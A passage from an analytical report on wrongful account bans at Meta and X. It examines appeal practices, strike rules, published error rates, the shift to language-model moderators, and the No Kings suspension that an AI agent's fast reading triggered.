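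The BBC then asked Meta's press office about him. Within hours, Meta banned him from Instagram again and from Facebook for the first time. His Facebook account came back two days later, but his Instagram account was still closed when the BBC published his story.

Meta has admitted that the first ban was a false positive and that the moderator was wrong to confirm it. The petitioners mainly want a person to review each appeal. Ryan seems to have had such a review, and it didn't help him. The moderator may have trusted the software's flag, or something in the account may have looked suspicious. Google's reviewers had also confirmed the flags against the two fathers.

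At least two users were suspended again after Meta restored their accounts. One of them, Yassmine Boussihmed, who runs a dress shop in Eindhoven, got her Instagram accounts back after the BBC asked about them, but Meta suspended her personal account again five minutes later. One possible reason is that restoring an account doesn't remove the signals that led to the suspension, so the software flags the account again at the next check. If so, to prevent this Meta would need to record that a person had examined those signals and found them harmless. Meta has not commented on either case.

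### Restoration through reporters, lawyers and staff

Lucia had appealed without result. She got her account back, without explanation, about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with Meta's press office. Arise TV's *Meta AI under fire over vile child exploitation accusations* reported that David, from Aberdeen, waited a month after Meta refused his appeal, then got his accounts back within hours of journalists contacting the company. RNZ's *Musician, Pacific leader, Northland grandmother* (2025) reported that some New Zealanders regained their accounts only after questions from the media. A children's intensive care nurse near Los Angeles told ABC7's *Locked out of Instagram?* that she went to a television station because she was desperate. Amira Irfan, a business lawyer in Florida, recovered her personal account by sending Meta a formal demand letter.

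Reporters pick sympathetic people whose stories they believe, so the high success rate in these cases is weak evidence about other bans. Meta may also restore some accounts to avoid bad publicity, regardless of the merits. But a press officer's query adds hardly any evidence to the user's own appeal. If Meta reversed a ban on its merits within hours of such a query, it could have done so when the user first appealed.

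### Two routes to permanent loss

Meta can permanently disable an account in two ways. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, gives the fullest public description of both in its decision *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026).

Meta also disables accounts more slowly, through strikes. When it removes a post, it may add a strike to the account, depending on the severity and context of the violation. It adds none for most violations in posts more than 90 days old, or for more severe ones in posts more than four years old, and each strike expires after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning. Later ones bring heavier restrictions, and Meta disables an account that reaches a set number. Severe strikes count towards a separate threshold.

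The faster way requires only one violation that Meta considers "egregious", such as posting child sexual exploitation content, making a credible threat of violence, or certain dealings in high-risk drugs or human exploitation. Meta told the Board that it assesses these violations case by case, considering factors such as "user behavior and recent activity".

Strikes protect innocent users from random mistakes far better than the single-violation rule does. Suppose the software checks an innocent account five times, with an independent 1% chance of error each time. The owner has a 4.9% chance of losing the account if one violation is enough, but only a one in 10 billion chance if it takes five. The real protection is much weaker because errors aren't independent. A shop that sells children's swimwear, for example, will post similar pictures every week. But strikes also notify the owner of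 the first mistake before the account is lost.

Meta needs to be able to disable an account without waiting for repeated violations when the content is as serious as an image of child abuse. But this faster route combines the heaviest penalty with the least evidence. A service can compensate by requiring more certainty from its software, or by suspending the account while a person reviews the case. The Board favoured something like the second option where there are mitigating factors. It suggested a long suspension with a fixed end, and noted that Meta's policy on egregious violations offers nothing between permanent loss of the account and letting strikes accumulate as usual.

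Instagram has even fewer intermediate penalties than Facebook. On Facebook, repeated strikes lead to suspensions of increasing length. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, and only stops them from livestreaming for a while. Livestreaming is open only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers, and many of those never use it, so for most Instagram users this penalty has no effect and the next one they notice is losing their account. The Board proposed a read-only period, in which users could look but not post.

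Users who try to learn the rules in advance may be misled about how many strikes lead to a penalty. One of Meta's pages lists a 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes, and another lists the same penalty after ten. The second page describes only Facebook's restrictions, although Meta counts strikes on Instagram too.

### Language models replace reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would move to more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. It promised to proceed in phases, compare each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and switch only where the AI had consistently outperformed existing methods. In May it announced that it would cut 8,000 jobs, including some in teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

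By June, large language models had taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to Meta's human reviewers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). For some formats, Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review work by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). These percentages are shares of human reviewers' work, not of all Meta's moderation. The Financial Times' sources expected the shift to AI to save billions of dollars a year.

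On 21 July The New York Times published an investigation into Meta's bans that included the case of Camille Hanson, a business owner in Portugal who taught English with her husband to nearly a million followers. In March, Meta notified her that it had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. Meta never told her which post was at fault, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. She could therefore only deny the accusation in general terms when she appealed. A week later Meta refused the appeal and ruled out any further review.

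The usual reason for a vague notice, to keep spammers from learning what triggered the suspension, is weaker when the violation is a particular post. The author already knows what the post contains, and an innocent author needs to know which post was flagged to explain it.

A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said that older tools had made all five bans the newspaper had asked about, and that the new ones make 13% fewer mistakes than people do, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). If he is right about the older tools, those five cases are not evidence against the language models. Neither is the 2025 wave, which began almost a year before the March announcement. But his reply leaves open whether the bans were correct and why the appeals failed. It also means that tools Meta now considers inferior were still banning businesses in the spring of 2026.

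Criticism of the newer systems comes mostly from inside the company. In November 2026, Meta employees told The Guardian that the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some moderation teams had lost half of their staff. The employees can see more than users can, but they were watching colleagues lose their jobs to the systems they criticised, and they gave no error rates.

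Some outsiders suspect political bias. Shortly after Meta suspended the American protest movement No Kings, *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the bans often affect queer and progressive accounts and that critics accuse the company of censorship. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The rise could reflect more bans or more people knowing where to report them, and the count does not separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones. Showing bias would require comparing the accounts with others that posted similar things from a different political position. Meta calls the accusation baseless and says it applies the same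 rules to everyone.

### When a thief breaks the rules

Athenia Rodney has run JuneteenthNY, which commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, for 17 years. Hackers took over her accounts, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She describes her own posts as family friendly. She sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles US consumer protection, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but none of this worked until The New York Times intervened.

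When a thief uses a stolen account to post something illegal, the software may classify the post correctly and still ban the innocent owner. A better image classifier wouldn't prevent this. Identity documents don't settle the matter either, because they show who owns the account, not who made the post. A login from an unfamiliar device or a sudden password change would be better evidence, but Meta holds those records, and the owner usually can't get them once the account is banned.

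Several people told the Oversight Board that Meta had disabled their accounts after strangers broke into and used them, though the Board did not say how many or check their stories. A reviewer who looks only at the post will mark such a ban as correct, because the account did break a rule, even though its owner did not. Meta's count of mistakes may therefore never include it.

The Meta cases that involve hacking come closest to Goodhart's law. Facebook's defence against scraping, described in the first section, disables new accounts more readily than old ones. That makes sense as long as age is a good proxy for honesty. But the rule also makes old accounts more valuable to criminals, who can steal one with a long, clean history and use it in ways that would get a new account disabled. If enough criminals do this, age becomes a worse signal because the service relies on it, and the long-standing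 users whom the signal was meant to protect lose their accounts. Showing that this has happened at Meta would require figures on how the age of offenders' accounts has changed since the company began to use the signal. Criminals certainly have the opportunity to steal accounts. The Next Web reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's own customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

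### The Oversight Board's first account case

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on whether Meta had been right to disable an account. Until then it had judged individual posts. Meta chose and referred the case, and there was little doubt about the offence. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had twice shown a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts Meta had referred.

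Meta's systems did not promptly review either threat. The journalist had to complain to employees she knew, who passed the matter to internal teams twice. The first time, Meta removed a different post, which had called her a whore, and gave the account a strike. It identified the two threats and disabled the account only the second time. The Board pointed out that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

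By then Meta had restricted the account ten times in a year, seven times for 30 days. Each restriction stopped the man from livestreaming, but the posts about the journalist were not livestreams. The Board thought Meta's slowness had disadvantaged him too, because quicker penalties might have given him more chances to change his behaviour.

Meta missed a man's threats to have a woman shot during the same period in which it was calling Ryan a danger to children. Moving one threshold cannot fix both errors. Meta probably uses different classifiers for threats and for child exploitation, so the first could be too lax and the second too strict, in which case it should adjust them in opposite directions. But the first team that looked at the journalist's complaint also missed the threats, and no classifier's threshold explains that. The Board suspected that reviewers lacked clear guidance on what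 counts as egregious.

More than 750 people sent in comments that met the Board's conditions, and most of them wrote about their own bans. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content. Others said they could not appeal or download their data. Some reported opening a new account to buy Meta Verified, a paid service that includes support from an agent, but getting no useful help. A few said they then lost the new account too, because Meta bars banned users from returning. The commenters chose to write and the Board did not investigate their claims, so the comments can show what goes wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it happens. The Board has no authority to hear such complaints as appeals.

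It set out five principles for Meta and other companies:

- They should publish clear and complete rules on permanent disablement, including the number of strikes it takes.
- They should give users detailed reasons, and tell them whether a government asked for the ban and what part automation played. A banned user should still be able to see these reasons.
- They should share information about accounts that make credible threats of serious violence.
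- They should let users explain themselves in writing when they appeal, and give priority to human review in borderline cases.
- They should publish how many accounts they disable, with separate figures for single violations and for strikes.

The third principle could work against the others. It would have helped the journalist, whose harasser kept posting on other companies' services. But if one company wrongly labels someone a violent threat and shares that label, the person may lose several accounts over one mistake and will have to find out which company made it. The Board wanted the companies to share good practice on telling real threats from rhetorical ones, which would reduce this risk.

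Meta had promised to implement the decision in a January statement, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), but the decision upheld everything Meta had done and so required no action. The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. It expects to make some in later cases about accounts.

### Who decides an appeal

Meta's March announcement said that people would still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. The Financial Times also reported that human reviewers usually handle users' appeals. Many users' experiences are hard to reconcile with this. A reader told AARP, the American organisation for older people, that a permanent ban arrived within minutes of an appeal. Several people who wrote to the Oversight Board had their appeals refused within moments.

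Six months after the announcement, on 24 September 2026, Jasmine Ault found that Meta had shut down her 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts, one of them for her dog. She stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Within minutes of submitting the appeal, she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News. The only reason Meta gave for shutting down her Facebook account was that it "doesn't follow our rules". She could talk only to chatbots, which couldn't solve the problem. When The Canadian Press asked about her, Meta did not answer directly and pointed to a post about its support, including its new AI assistant.

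Ault described no later round of appeal, so her case doesn't fit the first section's suggestion that software might handle the early rounds and people the last. Either a person decided within minutes, or software did, or Meta's system rejected the request without treating it as an appeal. In the last case, Meta's statement could be literally true but no help to her.

A user can prove when a refusal arrived, what it said and whether the account was later restored, but those facts don't show whether a person or an automated system made the decision. A human reviewer may have issued a fast refusal after glancing at the case, though it is unlikely that anyone read through 20 years of posts. A slow refusal doesn't prove human review either, since Hanson's took a week and the appeal may have spent that time in a queue. Meta answered all of the Board's questions, but the Board did not publish how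 many appeals against disabled accounts a person sees. It did say that an appeal is ineffective if it sends the same information through the same automated process again.

Meta could settle much of this by publishing the share of these appeals that people decide, how long they spend on each, and how often appeals over disabled accounts succeed, with separate figures for single violations and accumulated strikes. A high success rate for single violations would suggest that Meta needs a stricter threshold for disabling an account after one violation.

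Informal ways of getting help may now be disappearing too. The journalist in the Board's case got help because she knew people at Meta. In November 2026 a Meta employee told The Guardian that even with such a contact it had become "so much more difficult" to reach anyone who could help. Another insider had tried to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed.

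## What Meta's published error rates measure

Meta's published error rate for removing posts is much lower when the mistakes are divided by all content than when they are divided by removals. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and about one removal in ten was a mistake.

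Both statements are true because they use different denominators for the same mistakes. Users posted hundreds of billions of pieces of content, and Meta removed less than 1% of it. Dividing the mistakes by all content gives a tiny rate, which is nearly the same as the false positive rate because almost all content follows the rules. Dividing them by removals gives about one in ten, since precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The first rate is useful for estimating the risk that a new post will be wrongly removed, and the second for estimating the chance that a removal was a mistake.

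Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reported the totals behind these percentages: upwards of 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives the same figures. They imply roughly how much Meta removed:

- On Facebook, 36.5 million ÷ 10% = 365 million removals.
- On Instagram, 16.2 million ÷ 13% = about 125 million removals.

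These estimates are low because precision was higher than the round numbers. At 91%, the Facebook figure would be 406 million. The 0.1% limit is also loose, since 52.7 million mistakes among as few as 200 billion items is under 0.03%. Social Media Today puts Meta's users at 3.54 billion, which means Meta made about one wrongful removal for every 67 users in a single quarter.

In the fourth quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Otherwise the rate of mistakes stayed about the same. A quarterly average can hide such a brief increase. If mistakes on Facebook had doubled for one week of the previous quarter, Meta would have wrongly removed another 2.8 million items, but precision for the quarter would have fallen only from 90% to 89.3%.

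According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026, so about one removal in 11 or 12 was still wrong.

### How Meta looks for its own mistakes

To estimate precision, Meta samples the content it has acted on and has people label each item as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the result as a range with 95% confidence, and notes that labellers make mistakes and that the measure covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions.

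The range accounts for sampling error but not for labelling errors. A larger sample won't help if the labellers misread posts in the same way as the software or the first reviewer. If they overlook three in ten of the wrongful removals, a true precision of 90% will be measured as 93%. Careless labelling can also make the measured precision too low. If labellers mark 5% of the correct removals as wrongful and 5% of the wrongful ones as correct, a true precision of 90% will be measured as 86%. Meta's explanation of precision also contains a wording error. It gives an example with 98% to 99% precision but describes 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items as "incorrectly identified as violating", when it means correctly.

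Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes estimating the number of mistakes separately for each kind of harm and adding up the results, rather than applying one precision figure to everything. Meta does this because the overall figure mostly reflects spam. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Suppose Meta removed 300 million posts for spam with 95% precision and 8 million posts for violence with 60% precision. Overall precision would be 94%, even though four in ten removals for violence were wrong.

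Meta therefore has separate precision figures for different harms, but it seems to publish only the overall ones, so someone accused of child exploitation can't find out how often those accusations are wrong. For hateful conduct, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists how common violations are, how much content Meta acted on, how much of that it found before users reported it, how much users appealed, and how much Meta restored, but it doesn't list precision.

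The measure also gives every item the same weight. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta suspended the No Kings coalition's Instagram account for about 90 minutes on 17 October 2026, at the height of the coalition's day of protest. A count of wrongly removed posts might not include that suspension, and if it did, it could give it no more weight than a deleted comment.

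### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals

Meta can reduce its wrongful removals by judging posts better or just by removing fewer of them.

In December 2024 Meta removed millions of pieces of content a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The estimate excluded action against large-scale spam attacks. In January 2025 Meta began waiting for user reports before acting on less serious violations. It also raised thresholds, switched off systems that made too many mistakes, and sometimes required more than one review before a removal. By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the reduction as more than 75% on a weekly basis.

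A 75% cut in mistakes is hard to achieve through better judgement alone. Even if the share of removals that were wrong fell from two in ten to one in ten, Meta would still have had to halve its removals. If the share was one in ten all along, removals must have fallen by three-quarters. This is only a rough check, because the 75% is for the United States and the precision figures are global.

Removals did fall, though unevenly. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) counts removals that users were eligible to be notified about, which leaves out much of the spam. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, these fell from 1.1 billion to 790 million on Facebook but rose from 161 million to 169 million on Instagram. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that removals for hateful conduct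 fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million over the same year, and those for bullying from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

The size of the change also depends on the starting point. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reported that spam removals halved in one quarter, from 730 million to 366 million. The lower figure is only 16% below the 436 million that EMARKETER gives for a year earlier.

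The 365 million Facebook removals implied for the third quarter of 2025 are less than half of the 790 million in the first quarter. Removals may have kept falling, or the precision figure may exclude many of them.

SMEX (2025), a digital-rights organisation, called the drop in mistakes "a byproduct of reduced proactive enforcement". Social Media Today made the same argument and pointed to a 20% fall in Meta's proactive detection of bullying. They are probably right about much of the cause, but a person whose harmless post stays up benefits just as much whether Meta switched off a bad classifier or built a better one. Reduced enforcement harms people who see or are targeted by the posts that Meta now misses.

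Meta's answer is that there was little cost. It points to prevalence, an estimate of how often rule-breaking content appears, which it has described in report after report as largely unchanged apart from a few exceptions. But each report makes its comparison with the previous period, and the exceptions add up. These are Meta's figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
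|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The prevalence of violent content roughly tripled in 18 months. Some of that increase comes from the change in labelling, so the amount people saw may have risen by much less. But Meta attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, which is the trade-off shown in the first section's table of thresholds. Most other categories changed less, and nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026.

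SMEX also objects that Meta now measures prevalence against looser rules. If a rule no longer forbids a certain insult, the insult can spread without raising the prevalence of hateful conduct. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta's figures and the group's could both be right, since the group doesn't have to follow Meta's definition of hate.

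Meta made the number of mistakes a target in January 2025, and a company can always improve such a number by removing only the most blatant posts. But wrongful removals are a harm in themselves, and removing fewer posts does reduce them. So far this looks like an ordinary trade-off between wrongly removing posts and wrongly leaving them up, rather than a case of Goodhart's law. The number is misleading only when someone takes it as a measure of how well Meta's systems tell good posts from bad ones.

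### Language models against human reviewers

Meta told the Financial Times that its language models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. The figures are averages from internal tests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the tests to the months since March 2026.

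Meta tests its AI against its most experienced reviewers, so an error in its published rates is probably a disagreement with an expert. This standard is sensible but not independent, because the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals and may share the habits of the experts grading them. If experts and models both mistake a medical photograph for abuse, the test counts the decision as correct.

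It is also unclear whether "errors" means wrongful removals or all wrong decisions. If it means all wrong decisions, both claims could be true of a model that makes more wrongful removals than human reviewers do. Suppose people and a model review the same 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 break a rule.

- The people catch 800 violations, miss 200 and wrongly remove 100 posts, which makes 300 errors.
- The model catches 10% more violations, or 880, and misses 120. If it makes 13% fewer errors, or 261, then 141 of them are wrongful removals.

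Wrongful removals have risen by 41%, and precision has dropped from 89% to 86%. If "errors" means only wrongful removals, wrongful removals would have fallen from 100 to 87. Meta could settle this by publishing the two kinds of error separately.

If the model and the reviewers saw the same posts, the 10% figure also means that the reviewers must have missed at least 9% of the violations, because the model can't have caught more than all of them.

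The average may also combine very different results for different kinds of content. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, Meta's AI found more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If results that good went into the 13% average, the models must have done worse than 13% elsewhere, and in some areas they may have made more mistakes than people. Results for satire, minority languages and child exploitation could differ widely, but Meta has given no breakdown.

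The Oversight Board's co-chairs wrote that the new systems could reduce wrongful removals, among other benefits, if Meta's plans meet their goals (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). Some employees say the company lacks adequate measures of how the models perform, which Meta denies.

### When AI also measures the result

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was using AI to enforce its rules and to help measure the prevalence of violating content, and that its next reports would reflect this.

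The enforcement and measurement systems may miss the same violations. Suppose 100 posts in a sample break a rule and the enforcement model removes 60. A person who recognises nine in ten violations would find 36 of the remaining 40. If the same model does the measuring, it will find almost none, because it has already classified those posts as harmless, and prevalence will appear to be close to zero. A different model would help only if it made different mistakes, which is doubtful if both were trained on the same reviewers' decisions.

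The same thing would happen to precision if a model labelled its own removals, because its labels would nearly always match its decisions. According to Meta's description of the measure, people still apply the labels.

The next report credited language models with the fall in nudity on Facebook. The fall could reflect a real improvement, nudity that the new method misses, or both. The same report showed violent content rising on both platforms, so the new method has not made every problem appear to shrink. Meta says that people still validate its models' performance. The most useful check would be for people to label a random sample of posts without seeing the AI's decisions, and for Meta to publish the results next to the AI's estimate.

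### From posts to accounts

None of these figures gives the share of banned accounts that were innocent. That share depends on how the mistakes are spread among accounts and on how many strikes lead to a ban.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 innocent accounts and 10,000 offenders. Each innocent account makes 100 posts a year, and the classifier wrongly removes one in every 10,000 of these posts, or 10,000 in total. Each offender makes ten posts that break a rule, and the classifier catches 90% of them, or 90,000 in total. Precision on posts is therefore 90%, about the same as Meta's. For simplicity, the service checks the whole year's posts at once and then bans every account with five strikes.

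If the errors are independent, an innocent account has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of collecting five. The service bans nearly all offenders and almost certainly nobody else.

Now suppose the classifier keeps misclassifying one kind of lawful post, such as photographs of children's swimwear, and all 10,000 errors fall on 2,000 accounts that post such things, five on each. All 2,000 accounts are banned, so one ban in six is wrong, although precision on posts is still 90%.

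The results change again if one violation is enough for a ban, as it is for the offences Meta considers most serious.

| Rule | Errors | Innocent accounts banned | Precision on accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five strikes | Independent | 0 | about 100% |
| Five strikes | Five on each of 2,000 accounts | 2,000 | 83% |
| One violation | Independent | about 9,950 | 50% |
| One violation | Five on each of 2,000 accounts | 2,000 | 83% |

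If a single violation triggers a ban and the classifier's errors are independent, half of the banned users are innocent. This is because the classifier correctly removes about nine posts from each of the same 10,000 offenders, while nearly every mistaken removal affects a different person. A five-strike limit eliminates these wrongful bans but doesn't protect people whose posts the classifier repeatedly misreads.

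Raising the limit would protect some of them. According to Nightingale, a former head of safety at Instagram testified that it once took 17 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation to get an account suspended. In this example, a limit of 17 could ban at most 588 innocent accounts, but it would let every offender stay. Meta now lets users clear a first, non-severe strike by completing a short course on the rules, and it had removed more than two million strikes this way by mid-2025. The course helps someone with one unlucky strike much more than a shop that gets a new one every month.

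Many bans don't depend on posts. Meta says it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth (Meta, 2026). If just 0.1% of those 1.1 billion accounts were real, Meta wrongly acted against 1.1 million. The company also estimates the share of its active accounts that are fake (4% and then 5% in those quarters), but that estimate covers fakes it missed, not real accounts it mistook for fakes.

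Meta does not appear to publish precision for disabled accounts, whether they were disabled for being fake, for accumulated strikes or for a single violation. It does audit accounts banned under its rules on dangerous organisations, so it has some experience of reviewing bans. It could extend its sampling method to all disabled accounts, with reviewers checking the whole account and any sign of hacking as well as the post that triggered the ban. If the reviewers' labels were sound, a random sample of 1,000 accounts would estimate precision to within about two percentage points.

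## Bot, spam and abuse signals that misfired

A signal that once distinguished offenders from other people can suddenly stop doing so. Ordinary users may adopt a habit that only offenders used to have, or engineers may release a faulty update. A detector built to catch altered copies of illegal pictures may also flag harmless pictures, and someone with a grudge may fake the signal to get an innocent person banned. These causes need different remedies, and not all of the causes involve Goodhart's law.

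### The No Kings account and the Claude tool

At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time on 17 October 2026, Instagram took down the account of the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against President Donald Trump. The coalition was holding nearly 3,000 events that day, mainly to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. The page was offline for about 90 minutes, and the organisers did not regain full access until 5:33 p.m., according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026).

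Just after 6 p.m. Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, apologised and said the coalition's account had triggered automated systems, which can happen when accounts "post, share or comment at very high frequencies". The coalition replied that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*).

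On Sunday, Stone gave a different explanation, saying Meta's security systems had detected a tool that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts so rapid that they looked like bot activity. This fits the coalition's objection better, since an account can read thousands of posts while publishing almost nothing. But Stone did not say what the tool was, who was running it or what it was doing for the account, so the explanation depends on Meta's word.

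It is also unclear how unusual the bursts were. The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) describes the tool as reading at about four times the speed of normal human browsing. But Legum quotes Stone as saying the rate had "sharply increased (~4x volume)" that day, which suggests a comparison with the tool's earlier activity. If so, the software may have reacted to a sudden change in one account's habits. A protest group is always busiest on the day of its protest, so this signal is most likely to misfire when a suspension does the most damage.

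Common Cause, a voting rights group, accused Meta of censorship. Legum asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings, and the company did not answer. Meta's change of story gives people some reason to distrust it, but the story could also be expected to change if a spokesman had to comment on Saturday evening and the engineers finished checking the logs on Sunday.

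If the second explanation is right, Meta will see many more cases like this one. A person can read only so fast, so very fast reading has always been good evidence of software. It was also good evidence of abuse, because most of the software that read Instagram at that speed belonged to scrapers. It is weaker evidence of abuse, though still good evidence of software, now that AI agents can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Someone who asks an agent what people are posting about a protest may set off hundreds of requests in a few minutes.

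Suppose a service flags accounts that read in bursts. It has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to scrapers, and all the scrapers read in bursts. If one ordinary user in 10,000 also does so, the service flags about 100 innocent accounts, and its precision is 91%. Now suppose 1% of ordinary users start using agents that read in bursts. The service flags about 10,100 innocent accounts, and precision falls to 9%. It still catches every scraper, so managers who look only at recall won't notice the change.

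Raising the threshold would help only if scrapers read faster than agents do. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, found a similar problem with look-alikes on Twitter, now X. They had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, then tested how well classifiers could find the hateful ones. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. Even among the top 0.5% of tweets by score, 38% were offensive but not hateful.

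The scores were still useful for deciding which tweets people should review first. About half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. Since 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, between 4% and 5% of that top group were. That is about 16 times the overall rate, but far too low to justify removing the whole group automatically. A burst of reading could likewise be a reason to look at an account more closely.

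Because the supposed offence was reading too much, Instagram could also have taken the milder step of limiting how many posts the tool could open, and left the coalition's own page up. Taking the page down mostly affected supporters who wanted to read it.

X has dealt with the ambiguity by treating automation itself as a reason for suspension. In February 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that X might suspend accounts that operate without a human tapping on the screen, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). He told developers not to connect bots for now unless they used X's official API. Under such a rule, suspending someone for using a harmless agent is not a false positive as this report uses the term, because the user did break a rule. The rule would therefore reduce the number of false positives counted without helping the users who lose their accounts. Meta's terms have long forbidden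 collecting data by automated means without permission, yet Stone called the No Kings suspension an error, so Meta evidently doesn't want to ban everyone whose software reads quickly.

The No Kings suspension does not seem to be a Goodhart failure. People use agents to save time, and would use them even if Meta had never acted on reading speed. The case resembles the extremal variant, because the old link between speed and abuse no longer holds among the fastest readers, but Meta's use of the signal did not cause that. If scrapers began posing as personal assistants and Meta then became suspicious of real ones, that would be an adversarial Goodhart failure.

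### X's faulty spam filter

Around 12 March 2026, X suspended users in many countries for "inauthentic behaviors". Many said they had only liked posts, reposted them or scrolled. Some had private accounts that they used mainly for bookmarks. By 14 March, Bier had said that a new spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours, and that X had reinstated 99% of them.

The published reports of his explanation do not say how many people that was. Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026) reports that X suspended about 800 million accounts for spam and manipulation in 2024, or about 1.1 million every 12 hours. If the faulty filter had added 5% to the 12-hour figure, about 55,000 people would have lost their accounts, and 550 would still have been locked out after X restored 99% of them.

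The bug can't explain every complaint. One user said X had suspended an account with 249,000 followers more than four months earlier. After a company announces a bug fix, its staff can easily assume that the fix resolved every complaint made at the time.

Users also told PiunikaWeb that X had rejected their appeals within seconds. If X later reinstated any of them, it had rejected appeals from people whose innocence it accepted a day or two later. An appeal can't correct a faulty filter if the same filter decides the appeal, though nobody outside X knows whether that happened here. PiunikaWeb later reported that many people had spent days or weeks appealing before X quietly reversed the bans, so their appeals seem to have made no difference.

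This was a bug, not a Goodhart failure. Nobody had gamed the new filter in its first 12 hours, and correcting the code fixed the problem. But gaming may have made such bugs more likely, because X has to keep replacing its filters as spammers adapt, and any replacement can go wrong. According to Social Media Today, Bier expects AI to make bots increasingly hard to detect, which would mean replacing filters more often.

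In April, when Bier said X was suspending 208 bots a minute, some people lost alternate accounts they ran themselves. They had used these accounts to bookmark posts or quietly follow adult content, according to Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale*, which summarises a WIRED report. An account that rarely posts and doesn't show who owns it looks much like a bot, even to a filter that is working as designed. These suspensions were therefore probably ordinary classification errors, and there may have been no bug to fix.

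Individual appeals sometimes work. One user whom X had wrongly flagged as spam asked for a review and got the account back about 12 hours later, according to Search Engine Journal.

### Discord's harmless pictures

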